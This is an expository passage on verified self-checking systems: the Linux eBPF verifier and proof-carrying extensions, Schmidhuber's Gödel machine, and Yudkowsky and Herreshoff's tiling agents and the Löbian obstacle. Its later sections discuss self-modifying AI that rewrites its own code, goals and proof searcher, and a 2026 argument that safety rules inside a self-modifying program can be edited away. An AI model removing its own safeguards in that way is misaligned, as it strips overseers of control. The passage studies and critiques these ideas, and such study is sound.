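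The number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. This is called state pruning. For example, if the verifier has accepted everything after instruction 40 for any r1 from 0 to 100, it doesn't need to check it again for r1 from 5 to 10. When comparing states, it ignores registers that the program won't read again. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) date the first version of state pruning to 29 September 2014, three days after the verifier's core.

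The verifier simulates loops with a known bound in the same way, one pass after another. For some other loops, the program can use an iterator helper, which the verifier assumes will eventually run out of items. The verifier then simulates passes until the state at the top of the loop is one it has already covered. It rejects any program whose simulation reaches 1,000,000 instructions, counted across all paths. A loop with twenty passes and one unpredictable branch in each has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths, so it would exceed the limit if pruning removed none of them.

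The kernel doesn't run an accepted program exactly as its author wrote it. The verifier deletes instructions that a branch always skips, such as code meant for a different kernel configuration. It also replaces some helper calls with equivalent instructions, and a compiler then translates the result into the processor's native code. Unlike Omega, which rebuilt the player to suit the record, the kernel changes the program rather than itself. A few checks remain for run time. When a program reads through certain pointers that the verifier doesn't trust, the compiler makes failed reads return zeros instead of crashing the kernel.

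### A packet read with and without its bounds test

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page has a short example program, slightly simplified and completed here, that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, counting from 0.

```
1: r4 = address of the end of the packet
2: r3 = address of the start of the packet
3: r5 = r3
4: r5 = r5 + 14
5: if r5 > r4 goto 8
6: r0 = the two bytes at r3 + 12
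7: exit
8: r0 = 0
9: exit
```

After line 2, the verifier has recorded r3 as a pointer to the start of a packet of unknown length and has marked no bytes as safe to read. After line 4, r5 is a pointer to the same packet plus 14. Line 5 compares r5 with the end of the packet. If the program doesn't jump, the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the verifier marks bytes 0 to 13 as safe to read through r3. The program tested r5, but the verifier can apply the result to r3 because it has recorded that both pointers start from the same place. Line 6 reads bytes 12 and 13, so it passes. If the program jumps, it runs lines 8 and 9, which read nothing from the packet, so the whole program passes.

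If we delete the test in line 5, lines 8 and 9 become unreachable, and the program fails the layout check before the simulation starts. If we delete those lines as well, the simulation reaches the read with no safe bytes recorded for r3, and the verifier rejects the program there. It would do so even if every packet on the network were long enough, because nothing in the program establishes that. A test for 13 bytes would fail too, because the read needs byte 13, which is the fourteenth byte when counting from zero.

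### What the verifier gives up

No checker can correctly decide memory safety for every program, by the construction behind Rice's theorem. The verifier avoids this problem by giving up completeness, which means it rejects some safe programs. The instruction limit makes it total, since it must answer after simulating at most a fixed number of instructions. The ranges are meant to make it sound, because they should include every value a register can have, though they usually include some it can't.

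An eBPF version of Cohen's contradictory program would look up the verifier's decision about itself and make a forbidden read only if the decision was "accept". Unless the verifier can determine in advance which branch the program will take, it checks both, finds the read and rejects the program. This false alarm is harmless, as it is with Cohen's virus.

Other false rejections are more annoying. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported on a 2023 talk by José Marchesi, who works on an eBPF backend for the GCC compiler. He called the problem inherently unsolvable and said that many correct programs fail verification. Undecidability explains only some of these rejections. Even when a step limit and a fixed input size make safety decidable, the verifier may reject a safe program because exact reasoning would take too long and the ranges it uses are too coarse.

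In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) describe a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes a block of u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where u can be anything from 0 to 800, and then writes a second block of at most 800 − u bytes directly after it. The second write can't go past the end of the buffer, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier stores the second block's starting point and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and doesn't record that the two add up to at most 800. It adds the upper ends of the ranges, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

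Some of this imprecision comes from particular rules rather than from the use of ranges. In *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a multiplication involved negative values, the verifier discarded its information about the values and allowed the result to be anything. They wrote a new rule and proved it more precise. Because a rule can be more precise only for states that never occur, they also used a program to search for a real eBPF program on which the two rules give different results. Linux accepted the new rule.

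Developers often have trouble finding out why the verifier rejected their program. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where verification stopped, not where the program lost the information the verifier needed. In the buffer example, the verifier stops at the second write, but it lost the link between the two numbers earlier, when it turned each into a range. According to a proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021), developers often respond by making ad hoc changes to their source code or switching off compiler optimisations until the program passes.

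### Letting the supplier send a proof

The 2021 proposal was to freeze the verifier in the kernel and have applications supply machine-checkable proofs that their programs are safe. The idea is older than eBPF. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) named it *proof-carrying code*. The kernel publishes a safety policy, a supplier sends native machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the kernel runs the code only if the proof is valid. The kernel needs no cryptographic signature and doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the proof is about the code itself.

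With this method, the kernel only has to check a proof, which is mechanical, rather than find one. Necula and Lee tested it on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. They wrote several by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Each filter's proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without safety checks. The filters were faster than versions that used the original Berkeley Packet Filter interpreter in the kernel, run-time memory barriers, or a safe programming language.

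Necula and Lee reported that their theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof for each filter, thousands of times longer than checking the proof took. Sometimes the prover got stuck and the programmer had to add another axiom about arithmetic. This burden falls on the supplier, including one whose program is safe but whose prover can't show it. Packet filters are also short, so these results don't show how well the method would work on much larger programs.

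In November 2025, Hao Sun posted a set of changes, *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), to the Linux developers' mailing list. The changes keep the existing verifier and require a proof only where it cannot show by itself that a program is safe. Sun calls the system BCF, for eBPF Certificate Framework.

1. The verifier reaches an operation that it can't show to be safe. It goes back along the path and collects the instructions that affect the operation.
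2. It writes down exactly what those instructions compute, as formulas and not as ranges. Let P be the conditions under which the program takes this path, and C the condition that makes the operation safe.
3. It sends the formula P ∧ ¬C ("the program gets here and the operation is unsafe") to an ordinary program outside the kernel.
4. A solver there tries to prove that no input satisfies the formula.
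5. The kernel checks the proof. If it is valid, the verifier corrects its ranges, or drops the path as impossible, and continues.

For the 800-byte buffer, P is 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and C is u + (800 − u) ≤ 800. Cai and colleagues' version of the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest cancel u against −u, show that the write ends at byte 800, and derive a contradiction from the claim that it ends later.

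In Sun's example, a program computes a value that is always either 0 or −134, then has a branch for −136 that reads an uninitialized register. The branch can never run, but the verifier follows it because each bit of −136 is possible by itself. It finds the bad read and is about to reject the program. The solver's proof that the branch is impossible has 715 steps.

Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the unmodified verifier had rejected, and 403 (79 percent) now passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in no more than about three seconds. When Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, asked why the public collection held about 1,500 files, Sun replied that many of its 1,588 files were compiled from the same source with different settings, and that he had removed those the verifier analysed in the same way. The sample contains only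 rejected programs, so it can't be used to estimate how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general. The results do suggest that most of the failures in the sample came from coarse ranges, which a solver can make up for.

A related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, generates the proofs at compile time and stores them in the program's file, so the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver. Other designs replace more of the verifier. In Wu, Feng and colleagues' *VEP*, programmers annotate their C code, a tool outside the kernel verifies it, and a small checker examines the annotated bytecode. *Rex* has programmers write extensions in the safe part of Rust and leaves termination and stack overflow to run-time checks. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel must then trust Rust's runtime.

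### Errors in the checker

All of this assumes that the verifier is correct. It is a large program that changes with every kernel release, and bugs in its analysis have repeatedly let it accept unsafe programs. In a typical bug, the verifier computes a range for a register that leaves out a value the register can hold. This makes the verifier unsound, and anything it concludes from that range may be wrong.

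In 2023, researchers at Rutgers University built Agni, a tool that looks for such mistakes. It translates the verifier's C code for each arithmetic or branch rule into logic and tries to prove that the resulting ranges include every possible value. If the proof fails, it searches for a short eBPF program that demonstrates the error. Kernel developers have used Agni to repair unsound rules, and by 2026 it had proved the arithmetic and branch rules sound in versions up to a release candidate of Linux 7.1. These proofs cover only how the verifier tracks values, not pruning, locks or the rest of its code.

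In an account of four years of this work, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) report that some rules were unsound on their own, but that a refinement step shared by all the rules corrected their results. The verifier as a whole gave the right ranges, but only as long as no change to the shared step prevented those corrections.

A correct proof of soundness did not reveal a fault that lasted more than three years. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace the fault to branches that can never run. Suppose r1 is certainly 15, and its tnum shows this, but its range is still 0 to 15. An older version of the verifier checked only the range for the test "r1 ≤ 10", so it followed the branch where the test is true and cut the range to 0 to 10. It then used the tnum to raise the lower end to 15, which left an impossible range from 15 to 10. The verifier reset r1 to "any value" and kept checking the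 branch instead of dropping it, so it could reject the program for something that would never happen.

Agni's theorem about branches is that if values satisfy the test, the new ranges include them. No values satisfy the test on an impossible branch, so the theorem holds whatever the verifier does there. This fault did not make accepted programs unsafe, but refusing to run a valid program is safe only if the system can do without it. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which valid programs belonging to Cilium, a networking system for containers, failed to load after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its connectivity.

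Their remedy is to test, before exploring a branch, whether any value fits all the ranges and the tnum at once. Trying every value would take far too long, so they wrote a function that jumps from any number to the next one that fits the tnum. If the only numbers that fit the tnum are 4 and 12, and the range is 5 to 11, the function goes from 5 to 12. That is past the end of the range, so the branch is impossible and the verifier can skip it. On the kernel's own test programs and Cilium, the complete test added an average of 1.48 percent to the verifier's work. Mainline Linux has adopted the function.

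The proof checker in BCF had bugs too. Cai and colleagues found 13 when they set out to formalise it. Some of its algebraic rules were invalid, some proof steps went through unchecked, and some code accessed memory out of bounds. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. Sun had argued that the checker, at roughly 5,000 lines, is much simpler than the verifier, and that nobody has to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines.

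Their replacement, Keel, checks the same proofs. They wrote a version of the checker in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. They then wrote a version in C and proved that it behaves like the Lean version, makes no memory errors, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. With Keel, the kernel loaded the same real-world programs as with BCF's checker, and Keel rejected the forged proofs. Inside the kernel, Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker.

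Cai and colleagues list what users still have to trust, including the C compiler, the tool that prints the C code, their description of how the kernel's functions behave, and the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula. If that part wrote the wrong formula, Keel could accept a valid proof of it, and the kernel would run an unsafe program.

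## The Gödel machine: rewriting oneself only after a proof

With proof-carrying code, a supplier proves that a program is safe and the kernel checks the proof. The Gödel machine searches for proofs itself, and they concern changes to its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), to work on its task while searching for a useful rewrite of its code. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so will bring more reward than carrying on. Gödel's self-referential sentences inspired the design, in which the machine's axioms describe the machine itself.

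Unlike the eBPF verifier, which tests programs for safety, the Gödel machine's checker tests them for usefulness, as measured by a formula the designer supplies. The checker therefore blocks a harmful rewrite only if the formula counts the harm against it.

### The parts of the machine

The machine runs for T steps. Its memory at step t is s(t), which includes its software, p. At the start, p contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs in parallel. The solver can be any program, such as one that learns from rewards, and it doesn't have to be good.

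The software also includes a list of axioms, which cover:

- the hardware, with the effect of each instruction on the memory
- the contents of the memory at the start, including all of p
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a set of possibilities
- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of computing and acting
- the utility function, which defines the machine's goal
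- ordinary arithmetic and probability.

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine's program, p, can contain a description of itself without circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

Utility is normally the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step t to the end of its life:

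u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine has just read in its own memory. Invalid proofs therefore can't arise, and the instruction check() only has to test whether the last line has the right form. A program that reads its own instruction counter changes the counter by running, so the machine does not record any part of its memory that might change during the reading.

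The technique also writes a candidate program called *switchprog*. If switchprog runs, it can overwrite all of p, including the solver, the axioms and the searcher. A bit called *switchbit* starts at 0, and only check() can set it to 1.

### The target theorem

The machine switches when it has proved a statement of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

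The symbol ⊕ means "with this change made". The left side is the expected utility at step t₁ if the switch is on, so switchprog runs. The right side is the expected utility at the same step if the switch is off, so the old program keeps running and searching. The target theorem is therefore that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than continuing the search.

Step t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If too little time remains before t₁, the machine ignores the theorem and continues running. Otherwise, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog.

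### Why the machine doesn't wait for something better

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, in a particular sense, a machine that accepts the first provable improvement does not settle for a poor one. The theorem assumes that the designer can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent.

1. At t₁ the machine has two options. It can run the present switchprog, or it can leave switchbit at 0 and continue.
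2. If it continues, the old searcher keeps working and may find other candidates. The utility of continuing already includes the value of switching to one of those later, minus whatever the machine loses by waiting.
3. The machine has proved that switching now has the higher utility.
4. So waiting for a later candidate is worth less than switching now. If a much better candidate were due soon, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

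Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >. That machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse. The theorem then guarantees only that waiting would be no better.

The left side of the target theorem is the utility of switching, which depends on everything the new searcher will do, including later rewrites, if switchprog leaves a searcher in place. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine does not need a second checker to supervise improvements to the first, or a third to supervise the second. Löb's theorem casts doubt on whether a machine could prove such a theorem about a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

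A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in the sense that the theorem shows switching to it is better than waiting, not that it is better than every other possible program. If the old searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else before the machine's life ended, any provable gain is better than waiting, however small, even if a far better program exists.

Consistency is also too weak an assumption. Step 4 needs the target theorem to be true, and a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, if a system T is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that T can't refute the statement "T is inconsistent". Adding that statement to T as an axiom therefore gives a consistent system that proves a false statement. The argument works only if the machine can prove no false target theorems.

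### Replacing a slow subroutine

Suppose a Gödel machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns 1 unit of reward for each puzzle it solves. Its solver needs 100 steps per puzzle, 40 to read the puzzle and 60 to run a slow sorting subroutine. The solver and the searcher take alternate steps, so the machine solves one puzzle every 200 steps.

By step 200,000 it has solved 1,000 puzzles, and the searcher has a candidate with a subroutine that sorts in 10 steps, so that a puzzle takes 50. The candidate also deletes the searcher and gives all its time to the solver. Installing it takes 1,000 steps. In the rest of its life the new program would solve

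(800,000 − 1,000) / 50 = 15,980 puzzles.

If the old program never changed, it would solve 800,000 / 200 = 4,000 problems. But the target theorem requires a harder comparison, because the old searcher might find something even better later. The machine therefore needs an upper limit on how much continuing the search could be worth.

No program can solve a puzzle in fewer than 40 steps, since it has to read the puzzle first. Suppose the machine can also prove that its searcher won't complete another target theorem for at least 300,000 steps. The old program would solve 1,500 puzzles in that time. At best, a replacement would then solve one puzzle every 40 steps for the remaining 500,000 steps, adding 12,500. Continuing with the old program is therefore worth at most 14,000 puzzles. This is less than the 15,980 from switching now, so the machine has proved its target theorem and switches.

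If the machine could rule out another target theorem for only 100,000 steps, the upper limit would be 500 + 17,500 = 18,000. Waiting might still be a mistake, but this proof would fail, so the machine would keep searching.

It is hard to prove what the searcher won't find. The axioms describe the searcher's code, so the machine could trace the search step by step, but that would take at least as long as letting the search run, so the proof needs a shortcut. Schmidhuber points out that the proof only has to show which utility is greater, without calculating either one. In his example, switchprog doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Installing the faster version takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime, so the machine may be able to justify the change without calculating how much reward it will bring.

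The proof search takes steps away from solving puzzles. A machine with the same solver and no searcher would use every step on puzzles and solve 10,000 in its life. The Gödel machine in the example solves 1,000 + 15,980 = 16,980. But if it had found the proof after about step 665,000, it would have solved fewer than 10,000, and without any proof it would have solved only 5,000. The target theorem doesn't count the steps lost to searching before t₁ because it compares only the futures that are still open at t₁. A designer therefore can't use the optimality theorem to show that a searcher was worth including.

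### Improvements that the machine can't find

Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber derives this limit from Gödel's first theorem. He also notes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves any target theorem, so it runs its original solver for its entire lifetime.

Schmidhuber argues that this needn't worry us, because if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests, without a proof. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm similarly undid self-modifications that had not led to faster rewards. A Gödel machine could make some use of tests too, by recording the results as lines in a proof, but it would need axioms about probability strong enough to derive a higher expected utility from those results. The Darwin Gödel Machine,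 a later system, drops the proof requirement and relies on tests alone.

The machine can also miss a provable improvement because the proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber's searcher gives a proof technique with n instructions a 1/Kⁿ share of the search time, where K is the number of instructions in the language. It works in rounds and doubles the time limits in each round, so a technique that loops forever can't block the rest. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best technique would take alone.

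The constant can be enormous, because it is roughly one divided by the technique's share of the search time. For a technique 20 instructions long, in a language with 10 different instructions, the constant is 10²⁰. If that technique could finish by itself in a millionth of a second, the search might need about three million years. A rewrite could speed up the searcher, but the original searcher would have to find that rewrite first. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms at the start, but leaves open which ones.

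### False axioms about the world

The machine's axioms about its hardware and environment are unproven claims about the physical world. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to press a lever forever, and says that the machine may delete most of its software there, including the proof searcher, to press faster. Suppose the machine has an axiom that the lever will produce rewards forever, but the rewards stop after a week. The proof that justified deleting the software is valid and the axioms are consistent, but by the time the rewards stop, the machine no longer has the software it needed to respond.

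A false axiom can do even more damage if the machine records an observation that contradicts it. Suppose an axiom implies that an input will be 1 at step 5,000, but the machine reads a 0 and records it as a line in a proof. The proof now contains a contradiction, so the machine can prove anything, including the target theorem for a switchprog that wipes the memory. Schmidhuber's remedy is to use axioms that give probabilities instead of certainties. If an axiom gives the input a 99 percent chance of being 1, a 0 is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. The machine can still make bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong.

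### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked with him on an implementation. They presented the project in a six-page conference paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In a 2012 book chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, they restated the target theorem in terms of continuations, which are data structures that represent what a running program will do next. The machine compares the continuation "wait until time t, then run switchprog" with the continuation "proceed as usual".

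They described two ways to find a switchprog that passes. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate, such as a program that applies modern compiler optimisations, and copy its own state. It then runs both continuations on the copy until it can determine which is better or until time t has passed.

Most of the difficulty lay in self-reflection, which for Steunebrink and Schmidhuber means that a program can inspect and change its own code while running. A common theoretical model is an infinite tower of interpreters. Each interpreter runs the one above it, and a program that reflects gains access to the level below. No real computer can hold an infinite tower, but by 2013 Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system he called a "reflective bungalow", which gets the same effect with one interpreter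 and a stack of saved interpreter states.

In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink explained how Sleight lets a program choose when to inspect itself. The system divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to stop and inspect itself or another program. By default, Sleight pauses whatever a program is inspecting, but it can also let a program observe how inspecting itself changes its own state.

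Steunebrink considered the problem of self-reflection at any time solved, but the proofs still needed work. He was still encoding the rules for what each Sleight instruction does, which the machine would need as its hardware axioms. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are normally designed to reason about facts that don't change, and here the facts would include the state of the running prover. He mentioned Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle. Nobody has yet built a complete Gödel machine.

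### An introspection threshold for language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) connect the Gödel machine with language models that try to improve themselves. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold for self-improvement. They propose that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to choose its own modifications.

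A program can rewrite itself in a loop. It gets its own code, simulates that code for at most T steps, passes a record of the run to an evaluator, and has a modifier write the next version. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, provided the evaluator and the modifier always finish. The simulation is limited to T steps because it might otherwise never end, and because, by Rice's theorem, no evaluator can decide in general whether a new program is an improvement.

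The equivalence with the Gödel machine holds only after two replacements. Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with one that accepts a change only if the record contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and they replace the modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. The resulting program starts with the same code as a Gödel machine, makes the same rewrites in the same order, and behaves the same way between them. This is expected, since both parts that decide on rewrites now come from the Gödel machine. The optimality theorem carries over for the same reason, along with its assumption about the axioms. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues write that an introspective self-improver inevitably gives up global optimality and only approaches it as T grows, which is difficult to reconcile with that result.

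They also claim to prove that any program of their kind can eventually turn into any other program. By their own definition, however, a program's stored evaluator and modifier determine exactly one next version. A program whose modifier returns the code unchanged fits this definition and stays the same forever. They avoid this problem in the proof by substituting a modifier that works through all possible texts. This proves only the much weaker result that some choice of modifier leads to any given program.

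On safety, Zhang and colleagues argue that a rule written into a self-modifying program can never be secure, because some sequence of rewrites removes it. They conclude that the rule must be enforced from outside the program. The theorem doesn't show that every internal rule is insecure, because a program whose modifier never touches a rule keeps that rule. Outside enforcement may well be wise, though, for a system that can make arbitrary edits.

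The converse result concerns finite programs that receive no outside copy of their own code and can compute any edit to any part of themselves. They argue that such a program must contain a description of itself and a part that decodes the description. In their proof, the program makes an empty edit, which requires it to write out its whole text. This step assumes that a program changes itself by producing a complete new version. A program that overwrites its memory in place, as switchprog does, can change one cell without being able to print the rest.

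Zhang and colleagues reviewed other people's experiments, without testing any language model themselves, and concluded that current models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. In one study they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but another study found no such advantage when models judged grammar. They also note that an agent built around a language model may rewrite the code around the model but not the model's own weights, the numbers that determine its output. Whether a threshold exists, and whether crossing it would be sudden or gradual, remains open.

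### What stays fixed

Unlike Omega, the Gödel machine has no fixed part in its software for the Tortoise to attack. Its proof searcher and check() do the job of Omega's computer and rebuilding unit, and switchprog can overwrite both. Schmidhuber contrasts this with earlier systems by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which also search for proofs but have a prover that can never change. These systems cannot remove the slowness of that prover, which by Schmidhuber's estimate typically multiplies running times by far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

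Switchprog can't change the hardware it runs on. It can't overwrite the clock or the memory cells that receive inputs, and it can't change what the processor does with an instruction. A Gödel machine that controls a robot could still build itself a better computer, but it would have to use the old hardware to do so. Schmidhuber imagines one with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building its replacement hardware. In Sleight, the fixed part is the virtual machine that runs the programs. Steunebrink said that a program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine.

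The machine can replace its goal, which is expressed as a utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present function. It can't adopt a false utility function that assigns huge rewards, because the present function gives those rewards no value. In Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's notation, the utility function always comes from the state that does the evaluating, never from the state being evaluated.

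The axioms have the same kind of influence, since the machine has to use its old axioms to justify any new ones. The Tortoise could also exploit this by building a lever that pays out exactly as the axioms predict until the machine has deleted its searcher, and then stopping the payments.

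## Tiling agents: approving a successor that reasons as well as oneself

If a Gödel machine installs a program with its own proof searcher, it relies on that searcher to approve only good rewrites later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of trust in a simpler setting in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They imagined an agent that takes an action only after proving that it will achieve the agent's goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. If each agent can approve the next, the design repeats like tiles across a floor, which is why they are called "tiling agents".

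### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose agent A controls the valves of a reactor, and its goal, G, is that the reactor never overheats. A reasons in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and a description of the reactor. A is considering handing control of the valves to B, a faster agent that also reasons in T. A can read B's code, but it can't predict which valve settings B will choose, and it wouldn't need B if it could.

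A needs a proof in T that handing over the valves achieves G. The natural proof goes like this.

1. B will take some action. A can verify this from B's code.
2. B takes an action b only if T proves "if B takes b, then G". A can verify this too.
3. So B will take some action b for which T proves "if B takes b, then G".
4. Whatever T proves about B's actions is true. So if B takes b, then G.
5. B does take b, so G.

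Line 4 is the problem. Write P(b) for "if B takes b, then G". Line 4 needs

□P(b) → P(b)

for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if it already proves P(b). T would therefore have to prove P(b) for every action open to B, including draining the coolant. But then B's rule would allow it to drain the coolant, because T proves that this achieves the goal. The premise that was supposed to show that B is safe would leave B free to do anything.

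If B had only a few possible actions, A could prove P(b) for each of them separately. Löb's theorem wouldn't prevent this, but A would have done all of B's work.

If T proves only true statements, B will never let the reactor overheat. We can see this from outside the system, but A can't prove it in T, so A has to refuse a successor that is exactly as reliable as itself. A has the same difficulty justifying a plan that leaves later decisions to its future self.

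### Successors with weaker systems

Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about its own soundness, so one way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be arithmetic with a description of the reactor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for each statement P. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding axioms about T₁.

Suppose agent A reasons in T₂, B in T₁ and C in T₀. A can approve B because line 4 is then about proofs in T₁, and T₂ has the necessary axioms. B can approve C in the same way. C can't approve another agent that reasons in T₀, so it can only build a weaker one.

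Each agent in this chain can justify less than its predecessor. For example, B can prove that T₀ is consistent, but C can't. A's choice of its own system also determines how many generations there can be. The chain still ends if A starts at an infinite level. Let T_ω contain every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and only finitely many levels lie below it. Chains that start at higher infinite ordinals also end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

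How much this matters depends on how often the agent needs a new approval. The axioms of T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ take little more space to write down than those of T₁, since one rule generates them all. An agent that started there and replaced itself once an hour would run out of levels after 114 years. But if it had to approve its future self at every decision, and made a thousand decisions a second, it would run out in less than 17 minutes.

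### Chains that don't run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of an endless chain of agents in which none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, finds the constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable.

One is sometimes known as Herreshoff's waterfall. It is a countdown from a number that probably doesn't exist. A simple version uses ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Few mathematicians expect ZF to contain a contradiction, but arithmetic can't rule one out. Give every possible proof a code number, as Gödel did. Agent n reasons in arithmetic with one extra axiom:

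if the first contradiction in ZF has code number k, then arithmetic is consistent to level k − n.

Level 1 states that arithmetic is consistent, level 2 states that arithmetic with level 1 added as an axiom is consistent, and so on. Agent n can now prove that agent n + 1's system is consistent. If ZF has a first contradiction, numbered k, agent n + 1 assumes only level k − n − 1. Agent n assumes level k − n, which states that arithmetic with level k − n − 1 is consistent. If ZF has no contradiction, agent n + 1's system is consistent because ZF proves all of that system's axioms.

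Consistency is enough for a goal like "the reactor never overheats", provided the system can calculate what the reactor does. If agent n + 1 proved that an action was safe and the reactor then overheated at some moment, its system could also prove by calculation that the reactor overheated, so the system would be inconsistent.

Agents with consistent proof systems can still fail at a goal like "someone eventually presses the button". In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless chain leaves the button alone if it can prove that the next agent will get it pressed. If every agent finds such a proof, nobody ever presses the button, and they have all proved something false. So if their systems prove only truths, they can't all find such a proof.

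The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. In one version, T is arithmetic with a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. T also has this axiom for every statement φ about κ:

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T can therefore rely on its own theorems, but only after reducing κ by 1. This is safe whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is 7, then so are its theorems, which makes the new axiom true when κ is 8. The same argument works from each number to the next.

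An agent can take an action if T proves that the reactor won't overheat in the next κ steps. A can then approve B.

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If κ > 0, B acts only when T proves that the reactor won't overheat in the κ steps after B's action. By the new axiom, it won't overheat in the first κ − 1 of them.
3. Handing over the valves takes one step, and the reactor stays cool during that step.
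4. So the reactor stays cool for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.

B can approve C with the same proof, and so on forever. As one commenter pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no later agent ever discovers anything about κ, so none will discover that κ is too small to continue. T's axioms are true for every value of κ, so T can't rule any value out.

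The drawback is that T can't prove κ > 0 either. Suppose B proves that a pump's control program has no bugs. A can conclude only that *if* κ > 0, the program has no bugs. A also can't conclude that the reactor will stay cool forever. We can conclude this from outside T, because the proof works for every κ.

### A licence for one action

Weaver starts with a more modest problem. A machine M can perform some action once it has verified a statement P. It builds an assistant, M′, that only searches for proofs, and M′ reports a proof of P. M can establish that M′ is reliable, but from this it can conclude only that P is provable. M therefore has to check the proof line by line, even though it has already established that the proof is valid. The same problem can arise in M's own reasoning if M can show that a proof of P exists but the proof is too long to write out.

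The obvious remedy is to change M's rule so that M may act after proving either P or "P is provable." If M proves only the second, it still can't conclude that P is true, but its designer trusts the system and lets M act as if M trusted it too.

Weaver shows that this isn't enough. M might prove "P, or P is provable" without knowing which of the two holds. Either one would justify the action, but the combined statement doesn't. The condition could also be about every whole number, and M might prove only that each case is provable. No consistent system that contains arithmetic can always get from the cases to the general statement. For any number g, if the claim "g is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1" is true, a finite check proves it, and if it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. So the system can show that every such claim is provable, but if it could get from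 there to the general statement, it would prove its own consistency.

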